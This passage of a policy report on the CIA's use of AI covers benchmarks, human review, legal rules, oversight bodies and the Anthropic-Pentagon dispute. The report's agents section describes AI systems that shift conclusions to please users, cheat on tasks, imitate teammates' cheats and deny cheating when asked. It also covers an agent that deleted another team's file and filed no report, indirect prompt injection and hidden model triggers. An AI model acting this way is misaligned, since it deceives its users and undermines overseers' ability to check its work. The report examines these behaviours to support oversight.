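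The CIA plans to have AI coworkers compare drafts with these standards. This is probably one of the safer uses of AI, because as long as analysts keep checking drafts themselves, a problem the AI misses leaves the draft no worse than before.

Objectivity is harder to check. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave fourteen models invented data on prices at 50 hospitals before and after a merger, with a known effect built in. They then added hints about which result the user wanted, without changing the data. The models that were most accurate without hints were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most when hints were added.

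This working paper was about hospitals, and companies have since released newer models, but an intelligence officer could easily give a similar hint. "Find evidence that Karsa is preparing a launch" suggests an answer in a way that "What is happening at Karsa?" does not. An analyst could try both prompts, then ask for evidence against a launch, and compare the three answers. If the conclusion changes while the documents stay the same, the analyst shouldn't trust it. Accuracy scores alone would not reveal this weakness, and an agency that chose its models by those scores might even make it worse.

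### How often models guess

Language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false statements that read just like true ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures them with factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 50 percent therefore gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not half of all questions.

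In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 4 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, and otherwise declined or answered partially. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Suppose an analyst asks each model 100 questions and each answers 80 correctly. On the other 20, Argon would give about one wrong answer and Astra about 12. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in 100 of Argon's answers would be wrong, compared with one in eight of Astra's, and the wrong answers might look no different from the correct ones.

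Real models, however, don't all get the same 80 answers right, and a cautious model may get fewer right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable must have got about 22 percent wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. These figures imply that it got about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong. An analyst who wants leads to follow up might prefer Fable because it gets more answers right. Carbon would be more useful for a paragraph in the president's daily briefing, because it usually declines to answer when it doesn't have the correct answer.

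The directive says analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. A model can decline to supply a missing fact without breaking this rule, as long as the analyst still makes the judgment and explains the gap.

Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, gave a rate of 4.2 percent, which the company revised to 2 percent within about three hours. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best available estimate. Its figure presumably comes from a different test, with a different denominator, than the 59 percent figure, so a salesperson could truthfully quote 2 percent and a critic 59 percent for closely related models. CIA buyers would need to know the denominator behind each rate.

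The Omniscience test measures what a model can recall, so retrieval-augmented generation should reduce guessing. If the agency's files contain the answers to 15 of the 20 difficult questions, the models would lack the answers to only five. If each model answered the same share of those wrongly as before, the expected number of wrong answers would fall from 0.8 to 0.2 for Argon and from about 12 to three for Astra.

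Relying on AI assumes that the software finds the right documents and the model uses them correctly. A search may return an old report and miss the one that corrected it. The model may also cite a real report for a claim the report doesn't make, which is harder to notice than an unsourced guess because the citation looks like proof. If a spy lied to the CIA, even an accurate summary of the spy's report will include the lie.

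A useful test would compare an AI's finished work with its sources. Artificial Analysis does this for 120 legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. Work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. The CIA could build a similar test from old cases, for which it already has the documents and knows what happened next.

There is little public research on intelligence work itself. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, found that demonstrations of new systems had "substantially outpaced" their evaluation, and that tests with human analysts were largely absent. Outsiders have no good evidence of how much the Osiris chatbot improves analysts' work.

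### When analysts trust AI too much

A wrong answer does less harm if the analyst catches it, but people often accept a computer's advice when they shouldn't, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a bad suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favourably corrected fewer mistakes. Both results matter to the CIA because its officers work to deadlines and its leaders are encouraging them to use AI.

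Training may help officers judge when to rely on AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each participant identified a target in an imaginary military scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. All cadets receive military training and some instruction in AI, though the researchers could not prove that this caused the difference. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they contacted completed the survey, and a 12-minute exercise for course credit is very different from working a night shift during a crisis.

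More accurate AI may make over-reliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made significantly more errors of over-reliance with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is plausible, since an analyst who has checked 50 answers from Argon and found them all correct has little reason to check the next one.

The more accurate model could still be the better choice. In the example of 100 questions, suppose the analyst misses Argon's one error but checks Astra's answers carefully. The analyst would have to catch 11 of Astra's 12 errors to end up with the same number of mistakes, and would spend much longer checking.

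Officers can also trust a machine too little. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that let people overrule the software whenever they felt uneasy would not have prevented this.

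### Can the CIA trust teams of agents?

The CIA's planned teams of AI agents would take actions as well as write text, so they could fail in more ways. One such failure is reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies a test without doing the job properly.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such behaviour. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

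The model that guessed on 59 percent of the facts it didn't know was also the least likely to cheat on a task. Google's Gemini 4 models had the two lowest hallucination rates, but models in that family cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs. It might make sense for the CIA to use one company's model to answer questions and another's to run agents.

In one of Gray Swan's tests, an AI agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An AI agent at the CIA that was told to clear a backlog could similarly mark awkward reports as duplicates.

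The averages hide important differences between scenarios. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, which would mislead an officer whose work resembles that one scenario. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

Gray Swan did not design these tests for intelligence work. Its graders can see whether an AI agent deleted the wrong file, but the CIA may not learn for years whether an agent was right to ignore a report about a secret missile programme. The CIA can also limit what its AI agents can do. An agent allowed to read reports but not to delete or relabel them could not repeat the storage mistake.

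CIA work is more dangerous in another respect, because foreign governments write some of the material that its AI agents would read. They could hide commands in a web page or a leaked document, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan tests for this separately, and the ranking of models changes again. Faisal reported that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL usually succeeded.

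Even a very low rate of cheating adds up across a team. If 100 agents each did one task a night and cheated 0.8 percent of the time, the chance that at least one cheated on a given night would be about 55 percent. This assumes that real tasks offer the same opportunities to cheat as Gray Swan's, and that the agents don't affect one another.

The second assumption is probably wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

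Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. The habit also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't seen one. If the CIA's AI agents share a workspace, removing bad work from their view would be safer than labeling it "rejected", and human investigators could keep a copy.

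Asking an AI agent whether it followed the rules is a weak check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

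Logs of what the agents did are better evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. But no agent in the collection effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. More capable agents might try to alter their logs, so the CIA should store the logs where agents can't reach them.

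People still have to read AI agents' logs. NIST, the US standards agency, used software to search such logs for cheating and had people confirm each successful case, but warned that it could still have missed some.

### What human review requires

Officials say humans will stay involved, but whether they would still make the key decisions depends on how much of the AI's work they can check.

Two September 2026 articles in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, take different approaches to the use of AI. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers can't sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations or watch terrorists plan an attack, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret these things.

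On this view, an analyst who gives work to a model adds a step to a process in which nobody checks everything. A president who reads the daily briefing has never met the spy behind it, but relies on an agency that has tested the source, kept a record of past reports and can question the officer who wrote the latest one. Delegating to AI would be reasonable if the CIA had similar grounds for trust, such as knowing a model's error rate on the same kind of task.

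In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, worries more about moving too slowly. He describes six forms of "software-defined intelligence" and proposes investments and policy changes to bring them about. Without change, he warns, the intelligence community could be obsolete "before it knows it". He had made a related argument in his 2023 article *Agile Analysis*, which recommended startup methods for producing intelligence, partly because private companies could by then do things as specialised as collecting signals from space.

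The directive partly supports Schlickenmaier, since it requires analysis to arrive in time for somebody to act on it. But while a startup can release a rough product and fix it the following week, correcting a CIA report can't undo a missile strike that a president ordered because of it.

Along with the draft, a reviewer making the decision needs the question and instructions the model received, the passages behind each important claim, and the original descriptions of the sources. They also need the relevant reports that the software found but left out, because a draft can cite every source correctly and still mislead by omission. When reviewing an agent's work, they also need a log of its actions.

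AI might make some of this easier to provide. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief notes that finished reports usually don't include the alternatives an analyst considered or the biases they weighed. AI tools could record these in a log that others can search and audit. This would help a reviewer reconstruct the reasoning if the log records what the system did and not just a plausible explanation it wrote afterwards.

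Intelligence officers may be shorter on time than on information, and AI can save them a lot of time even if they check its work thoroughly. Suppose AI agents turn 200 overnight reports into a brief with 40 sourced claims, using 60 of the reports. Checking every claim takes two hours at three minutes each. Skimming the other 140 reports for anything important the agents missed takes another two hours and 20 minutes at a minute each. The total is four hours and 20 minutes, compared with ten hours to read all 200 reports at three minutes each.

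An officer who arrives at seven and has to deliver the brief at eight can check only 20 of its 40 claims. If two of the 40 are wrong, a random selection of 20 will miss both about a quarter of the time. The officer would do better to start with the claims that support the main conclusion, but would still have no time to look for omissions.

The CIA's longer-term ideas could leave even less time for review. Grunspan and colleagues imagine collection, analysis and dissemination happening at the same time rather than in sequence. The agency could probably produce routine summaries of foreign news this way, with occasional spot checks. For a judgment that could lead to military action, it would have to build in a pause and give the reviewer the authority to miss the deadline.

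Analysts could also write down their own view before they see the AI's answer. Kahn and colleagues used this order in their experiment, which let them see when advice changed someone's mind. An office that did the same could learn how often its analysts switched to the AI's answer and how often they were right to switch. This would take extra time, so it makes most sense for key judgments.

The CIA already has a way to measure the results, because the directive requires every agency to evaluate its analysis against the standards and report on the programme each year. Evaluators could grade AI-assisted and ordinary reports without knowing which were which.

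The CIA could also test its reviewers by planting errors in AI drafts, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test baggage screeners. It would remove any errors the reviewers missed before the reports went out. The agency could also count how often reviewers change a key judgment. If they approved 1,000 drafts without changing a key judgment, the software might be excellent or the reviewers might not be reading carefully, and the number of planted errors they caught would help the CIA tell which.

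## What rules govern the CIA's AI and purchases, and who enforces them?

The CIA can choose how its officers check AI's work, but presidents, attorneys general and Congress have limited what the agency may do with the technology. President Trump issued the newest government-wide rules on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). They apply to the military, the intelligence community and other agencies that do national security work.

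### The June 2026 memorandum

Agencies must make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", keep "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and buy from a range of suppliers, large and small. The main orders had deadlines of 90 or 120 days:

| Deadline | What officials had to do |
|---|---|
| September 3, 2026 | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, add a classified annex to the memorandum, and plan for enough computing power |
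| October 3, 2026 | Update purchasing so that agencies can quickly adopt leading models from several suppliers, start exchanging data and models, introduce AI training, and draft security practices and testing methods |

The CIA announced its acquisition framework almost four months before the memorandum, so it may already have done much of what the purchasing order requires. The order doesn't define "rapid", so an agency that takes six months to adopt a model could still claim to comply.

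The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. Contracts or other measures must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the government depends on, or materially change it without approval. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", though the surveillance ban adds little to existing law.

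Suppliers face clearer penalties than officials. If a company repeatedly violates the memorandum's policies, the government must end its contracts as far as the law permits. For intelligence systems, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) gives the order. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, which they must report to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. Officials who misuse AI "remain responsible and accountable", but the memorandum sets no specific penalty. If an AI system wrongly flags someone as a spy, that person can't sue under the memorandum, although other laws might allow a case.

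### The 2024 rules

The memorandum replaced one that President Biden signed in October 2024, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes. Biden's version came with a public framework. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes the framework's three parts: a list of prohibited uses, a list of high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and minimum practices for managing risk.

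Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. Before using AI for a high-impact purpose, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators.

The framework prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they gave readers a clear warning. It was still in place in April 2026, when Deputy Director Michael Ellis revealed the CIA's first AI-generated report. If AI produced the whole report and it counted as analysis, its readers should have seen such a warning. It is unclear from public accounts whether they did.

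The 2026 memorandum rescinds the 2024 one "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes Biden's framework. It doesn't preserve any of the old prohibitions. Rules that the CIA wrote for itself under that framework may have survived for some months, because agencies must update their internal policies after the new governance policy comes out.

Parts of the old system could also return under the new policy. Its drafters must keep it as consistent as is appropriate with the White House budget office's 2025 guidance for civilian agencies. That guidance requires testing, impact assessments and human oversight for AI it classes as high-impact, but it exempts national security systems. The CIA will therefore have to meet those requirements only if the drafters choose to include them in the policy. The memorandum does not require them to publish the policy, so outsiders may not learn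 what they chose.

The budget office shares the drafting with the Committee on National Security Systems, whose structure Trump set out in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The committee deals mainly with cybersecurity, so it is well suited to writing a rule against tampering with a model. It is probably less suited to deciding how much evidence an officer needs before acting on model output that identifies someone as a terrorist.

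Experts disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, calls the directive "neither deregulation nor acceleration." He thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. Nguyen has a good case when it comes to making sure the software works, since officials must produce testing methods by a fixed date. On people's rights, the journal's reading fits better, because the government replaced a detailed public list of prohibitions with a general promise to obey the law.

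### Information about Americans

Older rules still limit what the CIA may do with information about Americans, whether or not it uses AI. By law, the agency has no police or subpoena powers and no internal security role. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, lets the CIA collect, keep and share information about "US persons" only for listed purposes, such as foreign intelligence, and under procedures the attorney general has approved. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. When the CIA collects information inside the United States, or about US persons abroad, it must use the least intrusive technique feasible.

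The attorney general approved the CIA's current procedures in January 2017. They limit how long the agency can keep material that officers haven't yet evaluated. The limit is generally five years for the most sensitive kinds, such as private communications collected without consent, and can be 25 years for less sensitive material. An officer who searches the most sensitive material for information about a US person must, when practicable, record why.

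Even if the rules stay the same, AI can remove a protection that Americans had only because the CIA lacked the staff to listen to everything it collected. Suppose the CIA intercepts 10,000 hours of foreign calls, and an American student is speaking in three of those hours. Linguists might never have reached those three hours before the recordings expired. Transcription software makes every word searchable within days.

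AI could also help the agency obey the rules. Software could find the student's name, hide it from analysts who don't need it, and delete the recording on time. It would also have to delete the transcript, the search index entries and any summary a model had written, because these could still contain the student's words.

AI agents could make records of searches less useful, however. In 2022, the CIA released recommendations from the federal privacy board's staff about one of the agency's bulk data programmes. Analysts who searched for a US person saw a pop-up reminding them that they needed a foreign intelligence purpose, but they did not have to write the purpose down. An analyst has to put some thought into a written reason, whereas an AI agent that runs 500 searches overnight can produce 500 plausible reasons in seconds. An auditor would therefore learn more from the officer's original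 instructions to the agent.

Purchased data has weaker protection. The CIA's procedures count information as publicly available if the public can get it "by subscription or purchase". Phone location records from a data broker may meet that definition, even though the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to demand such records from a phone company. In May 2024, the DNI's office issued a policy with extra safeguards for sensitive commercial data, including limits on access and a documented reason for having the data. The policy was issued separately from Biden's AI memorandum and five months before it, so Trump's rescission of the memorandum probably didn't affect the policy.

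Vendor vetting can establish that a data broker is financially sound and has no Chinese owners, but deciding whether the CIA should hold the location history of several thousand Americans requires a separate privacy review. The CIA is pushing to buy faster and hasn't explained how that review fits into a six-month purchase.

### What Congress has put into law

Congress passes an intelligence authorization act for most fiscal years. A president can't rescind these acts, and the CIA may spend money only on activities Congress has authorised. The act for 2023 required the DNI to set AI policies, standards and guidance for the intelligence community. That duty doesn't depend on either presidential memorandum, although a DNI has a lot of freedom in how to carry it out.

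Congress passed the 2026 act in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, less than two months before the CIA announced its framework. The act requires a common strategy on emerging technologies for all the agencies, and the CIA's new buying process may not match it.

Nguyen wants lawmakers to use the next defence and intelligence bills to fund independent evaluation and to write into law the memorandum's testing and accountability measures and its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. He also points out that the government's dispute with Anthropic left open whether AI companies, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide which surveillance is lawful. For the CIA, the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first, and people can't challenge a programme in court if they don't know about it.

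### Who can check the CIA

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the broadest powers. The law requires the CIA to keep them "fully and currently informed" of its activities. They can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and cut a programme's funding. In principle, they could get all the figures missing from Ratcliffe's claim of nearly 400 acquisitions. Both committees are operating, but their staffs are small. A member who learns something alarming usually can't discuss it in public.

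Other committees can sometimes compel testimony. James Erdman, a senior CIA operations officer, appeared before the Senate's homeland security committee under a subpoena dated May 5, 2026. Paul and Johnson (2026), two senators on the committee, later warned against retaliation in a letter and sent a copy to the intelligence community's inspector general.

The CIA's inspector general works inside the agency and can see more of its daily business. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Ms. Robin C. Ashton* quotes the statute that gives the inspector general direct access to all relevant records and the power to question any employee of the agency or its contractors whose testimony is needed. The inspector general could therefore read a contract file or an AI system's logs and interview the engineer who built the system. The director may block an investigation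 to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees.

In 2014, the office embarrassed the agency by finding that CIA employees had improperly accessed computer files of Senate staff investigating the CIA. However, the office publishes little of its work and has released no audit of the acquisition framework or the agency's AI.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has the most experience reviewing purchases, and its audits of the Pentagon show how much an outsider can find, but it has much less power at the CIA. GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but the law lets the president exempt foreign intelligence activities from such suits, and for decades the CIA has declined to take part in most GAO audits. GAO sees some CIA purchases when a losing bidder protests, but it may see fewer if the agency uses more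 other transactions.

The DNI can see what all the agencies are doing, issues the directives that bind them and prepares their joint budget. But the current DNI, Jay Clayton, has taken on other jobs. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on October 5, 2026, that he would also lead the White House's work on AI, including broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. In November he also became acting national cyber director.

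A single official with all three roles could settle disputes between agencies quickly. But Clayton is now responsible for both promoting AI and limiting its use by spies. Under the June memorandum, the DNI helps write the security strategy and testing methods for AI, then submits them for review by several officials, including the national cyber director. Those drafts were due before Clayton took the cyber post. If they were late, or if officials revise them, he could be reviewing his own work.

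The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent federal agency that can read classified records, interview officials and ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside the government. Its main job is to review counterterrorism programmes, so it might examine an AI system that searches for terrorists but not one that tracks Chinese shipyards. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025, Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with one. Without a quorum, it can't open new investigations or issue reports as a board. The staff can continue some existing work, but the CIA has little reason to fear an unfavourable report until the quorum is restored.

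### The gold bars

On May 19, 2026, the FBI arrested David Rush, a former senior CIA official who had worked in science and technology. Agents found 303 gold bars worth more than $40 million and about $2 million in cash at his home in Virginia, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-CIA official stole $40 million in gold by making fake spy program*. OPB's *Former senior CIA officer took home gold bars and millions in cash* (2026) reported that they also seized about 35 luxury watches.

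The first charge against Rush involved much less money than the gold was worth. Prosecutors accused him of theft of public money, for claiming tens of thousands of dollars in pay for military leave to which he was not entitled. His lawyers called this "time-card fraud", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-CIA Officer to Remain in Jail After Partially Sealed Hearing* (2026). They also accused prosecutors of smearing him with "sensational" and irrelevant allegations, WDBO reported. A magistrate judge kept him in jail because he had the means and motive to flee.

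Rush pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud on October 6. He had made up a "highly classified" programme to justify buying luxury property in Florida and a separate "sensitive government activity" to get the gold, according to the court filing described in the Associated Press' *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026). He agreed to forfeit $194 million, more than four times the reported value of the gold, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme* (2026).

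None of these reports connects Rush with the acquisition framework. He began asking for gold in November 2025, about three months before the CIA announced the framework, and he wasn't buying software. The case is relevant because of how he avoided questions. The Washington Examiner reported allegations that Rush had presented a programme he had made up as a special access programme, a classified project that only a short list of people may know about. An accountant who isn't on the list can't easily ask what the money is for. Prosecutors said Rush had also claimed that high-ranking officials had authorised the programme. Someone with the right clearance could have exposed the lie by asking one of those officials.

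The agency also didn't keep track of what it had handed over. Court filings showed it had no record explaining why the assets were missing, according to SOFX's *CIA Found No Record Tracking $40M Gold Stash, FBI Affidavit Shows* (2026). The CIA deserves some credit because its own investigation led it to refer the matter to the FBI, but by then nearly $200 million was gone.

Ratcliffe has delegated purchasing decisions, which makes such controls more important. A manager can approve a $50,000 software licence quickly and safely if somebody outside the office later confirms that the supplier exists and the software arrived. This check wouldn't delay the purchase because it would happen afterwards. For a secret programme, the CIA would need a few auditors with permission to look at everything.

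According to the Federation of American Scientists, auditors gave the CIA's fiscal 2014 financial statements a "disclaimer of opinion", which generally means that they lacked enough evidence to judge whether the figures were right. The accounts may have improved since then. In November 2026, Raw Story's *CIA stonewalls the White House as the probe into its black budget* (2026) relayed a report that the CIA was resisting the White House budget office's review of secret intelligence spending. Raw Story's information is second-hand, and no public evidence links the review to Rush.

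### How much has to be secret?

The CIA has good reasons to hide a lot about its AI. If a foreign government knew which model sorts the agency's overnight reports, it could buy access to the same model and test thousands of fake documents to find ones that fool it. Foreign officers could learn from a list of purchased datasets which apps to delete from their phones. Even the name of a small supplier would give hackers a target. Ordinary public reporting requirements would do real damage, so Congress relies on closed hearings and inspectors with clearances.

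EPIC's main complaint, however, is about the rules, which are easier to publish. It objects that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights in practice. It also worries that the text refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when the Constitution protects many noncitizens too. The wording can't override Executive Order 12333, which covers permanent residents, and officials must carry out the memorandum in line with existing law. But an officer who reads only the memorandum could misunderstand whom the law protects.

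The civil-liberties groups have the better argument on whether to publish the rules. The Biden administration released its list of prohibited uses in 2024, and the CIA's procedures on Americans' data have been public since 2017. A foreign spy gains almost nothing from learning that the CIA must warn readers when AI alone has written an analysis. The agency could also publish yearly totals, such as how many times officers used AI to search for US persons and how many waivers it granted, without naming a model or a target. Intelligence agencies already publish similar totals for some kinds of surveillance.

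## What happens when a supplier restricts how its AI may be used?

The companies that supply the CIA's AI can also set limits on its use. In 2026, a dispute over two such limits led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three kinds of limit on Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions. In the commercial version, automatic safeguards look for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

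Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has weaker controls. Its safeguard gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

By January 2026, the policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

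### From contract talks to a blacklist

The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years. During that time it granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording in all its AI contracts.

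Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the terms. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, even though the second implied that the company was essential to it.

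Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Other agencies began complying the same day. FedScoop's *Amid the Anthropic ban, a look at how agencies have deployed Claude* reported that these agencies had to change or retire tools for coding and office work.

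Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said he thought they were "very close."

### The court cases

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws:

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
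| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on the military's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early decision | Blocked the measures on March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had first warned that the company might interfere with Claude during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Her final order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free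 to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the danger of tampering. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes the hearing in May, where Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company could justify the decision. Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the ruling.

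Both courts can be right about the law, since they applied different statutes, but they disagreed about the risk. Every large model is unpredictable, but Anthropic stood out because it had openly said which uses it opposed. That gives it a conceivable motive for tampering, and testing can't fully rule tampering out, because a model could behave normally until a particular trigger appears. But the government produced little evidence that Anthropic would tamper with its models, and a company planning secret sabotage would have good reason to hide its objections.

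Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

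The Pentagon has nearly finished replacing Claude. In early March, its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that about a week after that deadline, Michael said roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that it finished by then.

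### Has the CIA used Claude?

The CIA has quite likely used Claude, though no public source appears to confirm it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, without saying which ones. Amazon offers Claude in its top secret cloud, but the CIA has not named the companies behind its Osiris chatbot.

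More is known about the NSA. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, despite the blacklist. By late June, parts of the NSA had lost access to a later version (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Unlike the CIA, the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so its experience is a poor guide to the CIA's.

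It is also unclear which orders apply to the CIA. Trump addressed his order to every federal agency. Lin's ruling names 14 agencies that took steps to cut off Anthropic, but the CIA is not one of them. The designation that survived in Washington covers Pentagon work. It could still affect the CIA indirectly if a contractor that sells the same software to both agencies removes Claude from it to satisfy the Pentagon.

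White House officials stayed silent on whether agencies could use Anthropic's newest tools, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026). The Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models on June 12 and lifted them on June 30 (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026).

### Who should set the limits?

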